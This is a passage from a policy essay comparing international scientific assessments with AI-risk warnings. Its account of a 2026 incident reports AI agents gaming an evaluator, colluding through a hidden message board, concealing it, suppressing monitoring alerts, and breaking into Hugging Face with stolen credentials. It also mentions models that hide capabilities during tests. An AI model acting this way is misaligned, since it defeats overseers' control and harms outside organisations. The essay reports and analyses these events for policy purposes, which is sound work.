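In return, a government that has approved a summary can't easily dismiss it at the next climate conference. The IPCC's reports preceded the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for developed countries, and the Paris Agreement. The ozone panels assess particular control measures for treaty parties to vote on, but the IPCC does not. The parties to the climate treaties negotiate separately from the IPCC and usually need consensus.

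The IPCC is also slow. It produced six full assessments in its first 37 years, about one every six years. If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold between assessments, and governments would be discussing the wording of findings about models that nobody used any more.

### Which assessments influence policy

Researchers who study environmental assessments have found that new science is often a small part of what makes an assessment influential. In October 1985, scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, called for urgent action on climate change. Their conclusions about the science differed little from those of earlier meetings, but the scientists put new emphasis on certain facts, their group had greater international standing, and it seemed that governments might now act on global environmental problems. Over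 the next three years, extreme weather in the United States and the success of the ozone negotiations drew more attention to climate change.

Even excellent research can have little effect if it is badly timed. The United States spent about ten years and more than $500 million on a national assessment of acid rain, but the final reports came too late to have much influence on the 1990 law that cut the pollution responsible. European assessors, by contrast, built a computer model for upcoming negotiations on acid rain. It showed how much each country's emissions harmed forests and lakes elsewhere, and negotiators could use it to see a proposal's cost and effect while they were still bargaining.

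These cases fit Cash and colleagues' theory. They also suggest that assessors should involve future users early, because officials are more likely to trust evidence they have seen develop.

Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, so when they set up the biodiversity panel, IPBES, in 2012, they let its member governments choose the topics and approve the summaries, as in the IPCC. The drawback is that the panel may never assess a subject most governments would prefer to avoid.

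Researchers can more easily find out whether ministers cited an assessment than whether they would have acted differently without it. The ozone case is unusually clear because panel findings about particular chemicals came before votes on those chemicals.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The General Assembly excluded military AI from the UN Panel's work, so some of the most serious uses of AI fall under weapons treaties instead. Among these treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest arrangements for scientific advice. The OPCW, which implements the convention, has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts who advise its director-general. The director-general passes their findings on to member states. The board can set up temporary groups on particular subjects, and has done so for AI.

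AI could help people develop chemical weapons by designing new poisons. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported that they had changed a drug-discovery model to favor toxic molecules instead of penalizing them. In less than six hours, it generated about 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them, and a molecular design is still far from a usable weapon.

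The convention bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, including a new molecule designed by AI. But inspectors rely heavily on lists of named chemicals, and a new molecule would not be on them. Member states can change the lists through a simplified procedure, much as the ozone parties adjust their limits. They first added chemicals in November 2019, when they listed the Novichok nerve agents, 20 months after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. A procedure that slow can't keep up with software that proposes thousands of candidates overnight. Inspectors may get further by watching for the equipment and ingredients used to make many different toxic molecules.

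The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no scientific board. Its parties review scientific developments mainly at conferences held about every five years. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and decided to develop a standing mechanism for scientific review. Some parties wanted a small expert panel like the OPCW's, while others wanted a body open to every party so that rich countries with many biologists would not dominate it. Negotiators combined the two in a hybrid design, but in December 2024 the working group failed to reach the consensus needed to adopt the design.

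In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. Such a system might help analysts spot suspicious patterns in trade or research, but it could not replace laboratory inspections, which the parties have never agreed to. Most of the public evidence on AI and biological weapons comes from the International AI Safety Report and national testers, and no treaty body is responsible for turning it into advice for the parties.

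### Autonomous weapons

Since 2017, a group of government experts has met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. In 2019 the convention's parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a text that nearly everyone else supports.

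The experts in this group represent governments and can say what their countries would accept. They have no independent panel to tell them, for example, how often a targeting system mistakes a tractor for a tank, so they rely on whatever evidence, if any, each delegation brings.

The main legal duty to assess new weapons falls on individual governments. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. A government buying an autonomous drone should therefore check whether the drone can distinguish soldiers from civilians. The article does not prescribe a method, and governments seldom publish the results. Software updates can also make a review out of date, so a government would have to decide which updates require a new one. As with HUDERIA,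 the organisation that wants to use the system also assesses it, but outsiders can see even less of an Article 36 review.

| Treaty | Who reviews the science | How governments can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Independent expert panels, at least every four years | Tighten limits on listed chemicals, by vote if necessary |
| Climate treaties | The IPCC, about every six years | Negotiate separately, usually by consensus |
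| Chemical Weapons Convention | A standing board of 25 experts | Change the lists of chemicals by a simplified procedure |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The parties, mainly at review conferences | Act by consensus |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Government experts, and each state for its own weapons | Act by consensus |

### What an AI treaty could copy

An AI treaty could copy the fixed review date fairly easily, though four years between reviews would be too long. It could also copy the technology panel. Existing AI assessments concentrate on what could go wrong and how well current safeguards work. Governments would also benefit from a panel that told them which controls developers could introduce by a given date and at what cost. After the summer's break-ins, for instance, it could have advised whether every company could start monitoring its agents' internet access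 within six months. Engineers from the companies would have to take part, as chemical engineers do in the ozone panels, but their competitors and outside experts could challenge an exaggerated estimate.

The formula for counting chemicals is harder to copy. The closest equivalent is training compute, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends as the trigger for a treaty. Training compute depends on chips from a small number of suppliers, so governments can detect and count them. Above a compute threshold, auditors would examine models, security and company governance, and a network of national AI safety institutes could order developers to pause.

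The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed put the first compute threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Scientists also revise estimates for chemicals, and between 1994 and 1998 they lowered their estimate of methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential from 0.6 to 0.4. But the amount of ozone that a tonne of methyl bromide destroys did not change, whereas a better training method makes the same number of operations more dangerous. Some researchers therefore want to revise compute thresholds every couple of months, but each revision would take a year under the Montreal Protocol's normal timetable. An AI treaty could delegate small changes to a technical committee and leave larger ones to the parties.

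Measuring capabilities directly would avoid some of this trouble, but the tests are not reliable enough to certify that a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. He suggests first identifying the evidence that would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a controlled trial of whether novices can complete the steps towards a biological weapon, and then designing tests to match. That would help a treaty's parties agree beforehand on what result should lead to action. However, failing a test is weaker evidence of safety now that models can recognise tests and may hide what they can do.

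CFCs also had substitutes. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, so governments could ban CFCs without banning refrigerators. A company that wants the most capable AI model has no equally capable, harmless substitute. The comparison with CFCs works better for particular practices, such as running agents without monitoring, since a monitored agent can do most of the same work. Controls on those practices would probably meet less resistance than a limit on capability.

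Governments would also have trouble checking compliance with an AI treaty. Parties to the Montreal Protocol must report their production, imports and exports of ozone-depleting substances every year, and scientists can compare the totals with atmospheric measurements. No comparable system records what happens inside a data centre. Chip sales and electricity use can show that a company is training a large model, but not what the model can do or whether its safeguards work. Treaty inspectors would need the access that companies now voluntarily give a few testers.

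Rivalry between the great powers may be the hardest obstacle to a similar treaty on AI. In 1987 the United States led the campaign for controls on ozone-depleting chemicals, and its companies expected to sell the substitutes. It now opposes international governance of AI, and both it and China see a lead in AI as a source of military and economic power. Parties to the ozone treaty restrict trade with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. Trade restrictions would work badly against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips that other countries want. A double majority would not solve this either, because if an AI treaty required a majority of the countries with frontier developers, and only the United States and China counted, each would have a veto.

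Money could persuade other countries more easily. An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the ozone negotiations that CFCs were a "rich man's problem" and needed a "rich man's solution". The parties gave developing countries ten extra years to meet many of the controls and created a fund to cover their additional costs. In Kigali they agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. Countries without frontier developers might likewise join an AI treaty that paid for computing power, testing skills and help after cyberattacks.

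### Two reports at different speeds

Seeking government approval is likely to slow an AI assessment, but a faster one may lack governments' backing. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed dividing the work between two reports. The UN would lead a broad assessment involving as many governments as possible, which would take longer but give the findings more political weight. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on the risks of advanced AI, with less government involvement, so that they could keep up with the technology.

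Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed a single UN report that would be both quick to produce and backed by governments. Trager also worked on the earlier proposal. Experts would write the report each year, and a council of 40 governments would review it. Any council member could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 took part. A single government could therefore record its objection but would not have the power it has in the IPCC to hold up a report. A separate council of companies would advise the experts and could add its own footnotes if its members were unanimous.

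Twenty-seven governments could still delete a true but unwelcome finding, such as one about surveillance. Morse and colleagues accept some political influence because they think governments will use a report more if they have approved it. The General Assembly, by contrast, gave governments no power over the UN Panel's text.

Bommasani argues that AI also lacks a process through which scientists work out what they agree on. He regards the Safety Report as the best available synthesis of evidence, but does not think its writers should also have to build a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to pilot such a process. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, so the process could include far more researchers than a panel of 40. But NeurIPS relies heavily on AI industry funding, and many of the people voting on a statement about regulation would work for the companies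 concerned.

The Safety Report and the UN Panel's report now resemble the two reports that Pouget and colleagues had in mind, one narrow and one broad. Both appear about once a year, but governments approve neither text. The UN Panel's wide membership gives it more legitimacy than the Safety Report, but no government has committed itself to the findings. Governments could make that commitment by approving a short joint summary every two or three years, with footnotes for those that disagree. The scientists could keep publishing their own reports in the meantime.

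## What assessments and warnings have each contributed to policy

No government has committed itself to the findings of the Safety Report or the UN Panel, but officials may still have acted on them. An assessment or a warning can influence policy by putting a subject on the agenda, supplying the wording of a law, prompting governments to spend money or changing a decision. A changed decision is the hardest to prove because it requires knowing what officials would otherwise have done.

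A warning that coincides with a policy decision did not necessarily influence it. When the UN General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, employees were leaving AI companies over their practices, as Euronews (2026) reported. Mrinank Sharma, a former safety researcher at Anthropic, warned in an open letter that "the world is in peril". These departures did not help to create the panel, because the General Assembly had set it up six months earlier. Applications for seats had closed in October.

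Officials' own words and plans are better evidence of a report's influence. A minister may cite the report, copy a detail that could hardly have come from anywhere else, or drop an existing plan after reading it. But citations can mislead, because ministers also cite reports to justify decisions they have already made and pick up ideas from reports they never mention.

### From the 2023 letters to Bletchley

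The Future of Life Institute published the pause letter on 22 March 2023. In April, Brando Benifei and other members of the European Parliament replied with an open letter. They disagreed with the pause letter's more alarmist statements but agreed that AI needed political attention. They promised that the AI Act would include rules for the most powerful models, and they called for a world summit. Their reply is direct evidence that the pause letter reached the political agenda, but weaker evidence that it changed the Act, because EU governments had already proposed rules for general-purpose AI in 2022.

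Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May. The extinction statement came out on 30 May, and Sunak announced the Bletchley summit eight days later. In a speech on 26 October, less than a week before the summit, he quoted the statement to explain why governments had to take the risk seriously, and then told listeners not to lose sleep over it. The statement clearly helped him make the case for the summit, though he might have held it anyway.

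The link from the summit to the Safety Report is the best documented, because the countries at Bletchley agreed to support the review and Britain commissioned it. Sunak said in his October speech that the IPCC had inspired the idea. The pause letter and the extinction statement helped to bring governments together, but neither had asked for such a review, so the decision to create one was the officials' own.

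The link between the letters and the first government institute is the weakest. Britain announced a taskforce on large AI models on 13 March 2023, nine days before the pause letter, so the letters can't explain the original plan. The taskforce received £100 million in April, and Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now AISI, that November. Ministers first described the taskforce as a way to build and adopt safe AI in Britain, but it ended up testing models for dangerous abilities. The letters may help explain that change, though Sunak's talks with the companies could explain it too.

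### From assessments to law

Assessments appeared too late to influence much of the binding law on AI. Negotiators settled the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023 and the text of the Council of Europe's convention in March 2024, before the interim Safety Report appeared in May 2024. The UN Panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, after California and New York had passed their laws and President Trump had signed Order 14409.

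California's SB 53 is the most likely place to find the Safety Report's influence, because legislators passed it eight months after the report's first full edition. They credit a working group of experts convened by the state's governor in the law's opening section, not the Safety Report. The working group did cite the Safety Report in its final report of June 2025. It also recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in the law. But the Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, so those ideas must have come from elsewhere. At most, the working group drew some of its account of the risks from the Safety Report.

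The EU's Code of Practice shows how an assessment can influence policy without being cited. Bengio was one of the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter while he was also chairing the Safety Report. The Code's four compulsory risks are also among the eight in the 2026 Safety Report, but the Code came first, so the overlap may only mean that the same experts worried about the same things in both.

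Summit statements refer to assessments more clearly but contain fewer commitments. Governments mentioned the interim Safety Report in the texts they agreed at Seoul in May 2024, but mentioning a report does not commit anyone to act on it. The evidence that assessments shaped policy is weaker for AI than for the ozone treaty, whose parties voted on particular chemicals after expert panels had reported on them. Lawmakers have not traced any legal duty on AI to a particular finding of the Safety Report or the UN Panel.

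The best-documented effect of an expert report at the UN was the creation of a scientific panel. The UN's advisory body put the panel first among its recommendations, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024), and governments agreed to create one. The UN Panel must now present its findings at every Global Dialogue, as the Center on International Cooperation notes. However, until governments agree on what international AI governance should cover, there is no particular decision for those findings to inform.

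### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of assessments and warnings because both had described something like it in advance. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of AI agents that were each supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

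Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. In their messages and reasoning, agents assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had reached their answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hundreds of agents were trying to get around a check that, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built.

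*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents were using and wiped their message board, but agents set up a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

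### Who had seen it coming

Bengio made the closest forecast at a public session on the Safety Report in February 2026, when he described a growing risk from agents that work for long periods, have access to credentials and the internet, and interact with one another (Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026)). Five months later, agents used stolen credentials, got onto the internet and coordinated through a message board.

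Ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began, the UN Panel published a Preliminary Report warning that there were "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", as Rudaw reported. Hugging Face said the intrusion matched an attack by AI agents that the industry had been forecasting, according to *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026).

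The 2026 Safety Report is harder to judge. It described loss of control in detail but concluded, from evidence up to December 2025, that systems lacked the capabilities for it. The July attack doesn't directly contradict that conclusion, because the report reserves "loss of control" for cases in which regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible, and the attack ended. But agents improved quickly after the report's evidence cutoff. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* gives the UN Panel's estimate that the length of tasks agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, agents in July could handle tasks two to three and a half times as long as in December.

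None of these forecasts specified which server an engineer should isolate, but Bengio's description was specific enough to use as a checklist. People who ran tests had heard it, including AISI's director, Adam Beaumont, who was on the same panel in February. AISI had not turned the finding into a rule for its tests, and in July it gave its own agents open internet access without watching what they did online. Some of them attacked outsiders.

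### Four months of responses

The table counts the days from Hugging Face's first public disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Who responded | What they did | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed an intrusion by AI agents | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Acknowledged that its models were responsible | 5 |
| 26 August | Independent investigators and OpenAI | Published separate reports | 41 |
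| 21 September | UN Panel | Published its brief | 67 |
| 16 November | California | Sued OpenAI | 123 |

OpenAI said little about the attack at first. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 24 July Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and others wanted far more detail. Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement (Fortune, 2026). The investigators arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July. Public pressure may have helped them gain access, but *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already promised to support a joint investigation when it acknowledged the attack.

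Two of the investigators worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, another research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted free access to its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the period they could study, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later compromise of its own infrastructure. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

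The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they call those agents "often-unreliable". They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this worry affected some judgements during editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Few people who write open letters explain their own incentives so frankly. The admission also shows how much the investigators depended on the company's goodwill.

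METR wants investigators to also look for the causes of such behaviour in a model's training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, that could take weeks or months, but a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. The August investigation was closer to the narrower kind, and the UN Panel could build on it less than four weeks later.

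### The UN Panel's brief

The UN Panel's brief separates what happened from what might happen next. The Panel accepts that agents got around limits on their network access, exchanged messages between runs that should have been isolated, cheated an evaluator, tried to conceal this and broke into parts of both companies' systems, all without a person directing each step. It bases this on the companies' disclosures and the investigators' report, not on evidence it gathered itself (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*).

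They then use wider research to consider how the same mechanisms could work in more capable agents. They define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. They do not predict that it will happen or give a probability or date, but they also do not treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. In their view, stopping one attack does not guarantee that people could stop the next.

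Separating the two explanations is useful because they call for different responses. If companies overlooked basic security, which the panel calls the default interpretation, they can isolate their tests better and monitor them. If training leads agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions, as the panel also fears, stronger isolation may only delay the problem. A government can act on the first explanation now while funding research on the second.

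Definitions of loss of control also differ. The attack could count as a loss of control under the UN Panel's definition but not under the Safety Report's stricter one. California says that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. A minister who compared these documents without checking how each defines the term might mistake a difference in definitions for a disagreement about the facts.

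The panel issued no recommendations and only reviewed options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. But UN News' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) presented the panel's brief as a call for new safeguards. The panel's own press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), added to the confusion by quoting a member who said "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones".

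In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the brief's whole approach. They ask why the panel chose this incident first. They argue that OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal without workable legitimate options, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the panel treated a company's poor oversight as a puzzle about the model. They also criticize the panel's members for disclaiming any suggestion of humanlike minds but then writing that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the group.

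They are right about that wording, and right that governments can hold a company liable without settling the debate on extinction. The panel mentions liability but stresses the difficulties, such as proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care. The technical questions still matter for liability. If ordinary isolation would have stopped the agents, OpenAI's failure to provide it looks careless. If the agents could have gotten around any isolation then available, a court might instead ask whether OpenAI should have run the test at all.

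### California goes to court

California has taken the route that Tucker and colleagues favour. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to any industry, so he doesn't need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

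Bonta uses warnings to argue that the attack was foreseeable. He points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and quotes current and former employees who see a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". A company can't easily claim to be surprised by a danger that it and its staff have described in public. Warnings can be useful in this way even if no legislator acts on them, though the people who issued them may not have intended this use.

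California also learned of incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. The company acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. Bonta says it still refuses to give details of them all. The independent investigators saw OpenAI's transcripts by invitation and could study only the period OpenAI chose. The state could issue a subpoena, though that does not guarantee a full answer either.

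*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's own report that some of its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, so other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. That is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

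The court has not ruled on any of this. California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than a penalty of that size.

### Assessments and warnings compared

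| | Assessments | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 41 days for the independent investigation and 67 for the UN brief; about a year between Safety Reports | Eight days until experts were calling for fuller disclosure; about three months until 400 scientists signed a letter |
| Precision | The investigators counted agents and messages; the UN Panel gave no probability of severe loss of control | The best-known letters give no probability |
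| Legitimacy | Governments approved the UN Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, but critics question its donors and methods | Signatories speak only for themselves, though some lists cross party lines |
| Correction | The UN Panel promises to post new versions and list the old ones | Organisers can publish a new letter without explaining what changed |
| Effect on decisions | The UN's advisory body led governments to create a panel | Sunak used the extinction statement to argue for a summit; Bonta quoted employees in court |

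The independent investigators' work shows that assessors can correct their errors quickly. After they pointed out gaps in the data behind their second private report, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. On that visit, they also learned that they had misunderstood a name the agents used. There is no similar procedure for finding and fixing an error in an open letter after thousands of people have signed it.

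A warning can be more specific than an assessment. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The UN Panel declined to give such a number. But one expert's estimate is weak evidence of how other experts would answer, and if the event happened, nobody would be left to confirm the forecast.

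One person can write both an assessment and a warning and keep them separate. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the independent investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said that it might be the last. The investigator presented this as a personal view, not that of an employer or the other investigators. Readers can check the number of agents against the evidence and method in the formal report, but the data could not settle whether another warning will come in time.

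Disclosure of the incident itself had the clearest effect on a company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The disclosure was easier to act on than a general warning or an annual synthesis would have been, because it revealed a specific failure that Anthropic could look for.

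### Do assessments cause delay?

Anyone who wants to postpone regulation can ask for another study, and the UN's process gives some reason to worry about such delays. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, and governments will review the Global Digital Compact that September, 14 months after the attack. If the length of tasks that agents can handle keeps doubling every four to seven months, agents will by then manage tasks 4 to 11 times as long as they could at the time of the attack. An official who opposes new rules could also quote the panel's statement that there is "no reliable estimate" of how likely the worst outcomes are.

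The panel acknowledges the evidence dilemma in its Preliminary Report (beSpacific's *UN*). At the launch, Secretary-General Guterres urged governments not to wait (UN News' *‘The science is here’*, 2026), but neither he nor the panel can make them act.

However, legislators have generally not waited for the assessments. The European Union agreed on the AI Act before the interim Safety Report came out, and California and New York passed their laws before the UN Panel had members.

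The Trump administration, which rejects international governance of AI, voted against the panel and declined to back the 2026 Safety Report. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that assessment suits opponents of regulation, because a government that wanted an excuse for delay should welcome a slow panel with no power to make recommendations. Other governments could still use the panel to delay regulation.

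### Do warnings waste trust and mislead lawmakers?

The pause letter illustrates one argument against informal warnings. Developers did not pause and no global catastrophe followed, so people who remember the letter may pay less attention to the next one. Lawmakers who learn about AI mainly from such letters might also prepare for a distant superintelligence and neglect the poor isolation and monitoring that made the July attack possible. Bonta complains that talk of "rogue" AI has obscured a simpler story about negligence.

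The pause letter did not predict a catastrophe by any particular date, so the absence of one does not prove the letter or its critics right. It is uncertain how that absence has affected trust in the scientists who warn about AI. Polls in autumn 2026 still showed widespread concern about AI, but people can be worried about it without trusting those scientists. To measure the effect, researchers would need to ask the same people about their trust before and after a warning that seemed to fail.

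The laws themselves are better evidence, and they don't suggest that the letters seriously misled lawmakers. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 contains a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Both require developers to assess their models' risks and report serious incidents, and the AI Act also requires them to protect their models and hardware against intruders. Lawmakers' decisions about the laws' scope created the gaps that the July attack exposed, such as the exemption for models still in development. Many of the letters' signatories want those gaps closed.

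### Who sets the agenda and who settles the terms

One way to reconcile the evidence is that warnings get governments to take up a risk, and assessments then determine the details of the policy. This fits the ozone case fairly well, since chemists raised the alarm and expert panels later informed the limits on particular chemicals. It also fits 2023, when Sunak used the extinction statement to argue for a summit and governments then commissioned the Safety Report.

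Warnings have helped set the agenda for AI policy, but assessments have not yet settled the terms of a binding law. Letters contributed to the agenda, as did meetings with company leaders, and in 2026 the break-in at Hugging Face probably did more than any letter. Negotiators chose the AI Act's compute threshold before the first Safety Report, and companies still choose their own acceptable levels of risk. To settle terms, assessors would have to answer narrower questions, such as which capabilities an agent must lack before its developer may connect it to the internet. The UN Panel could address that question in a thematic brief by comparing how well different precautions work and leaving governments to decide which to require.
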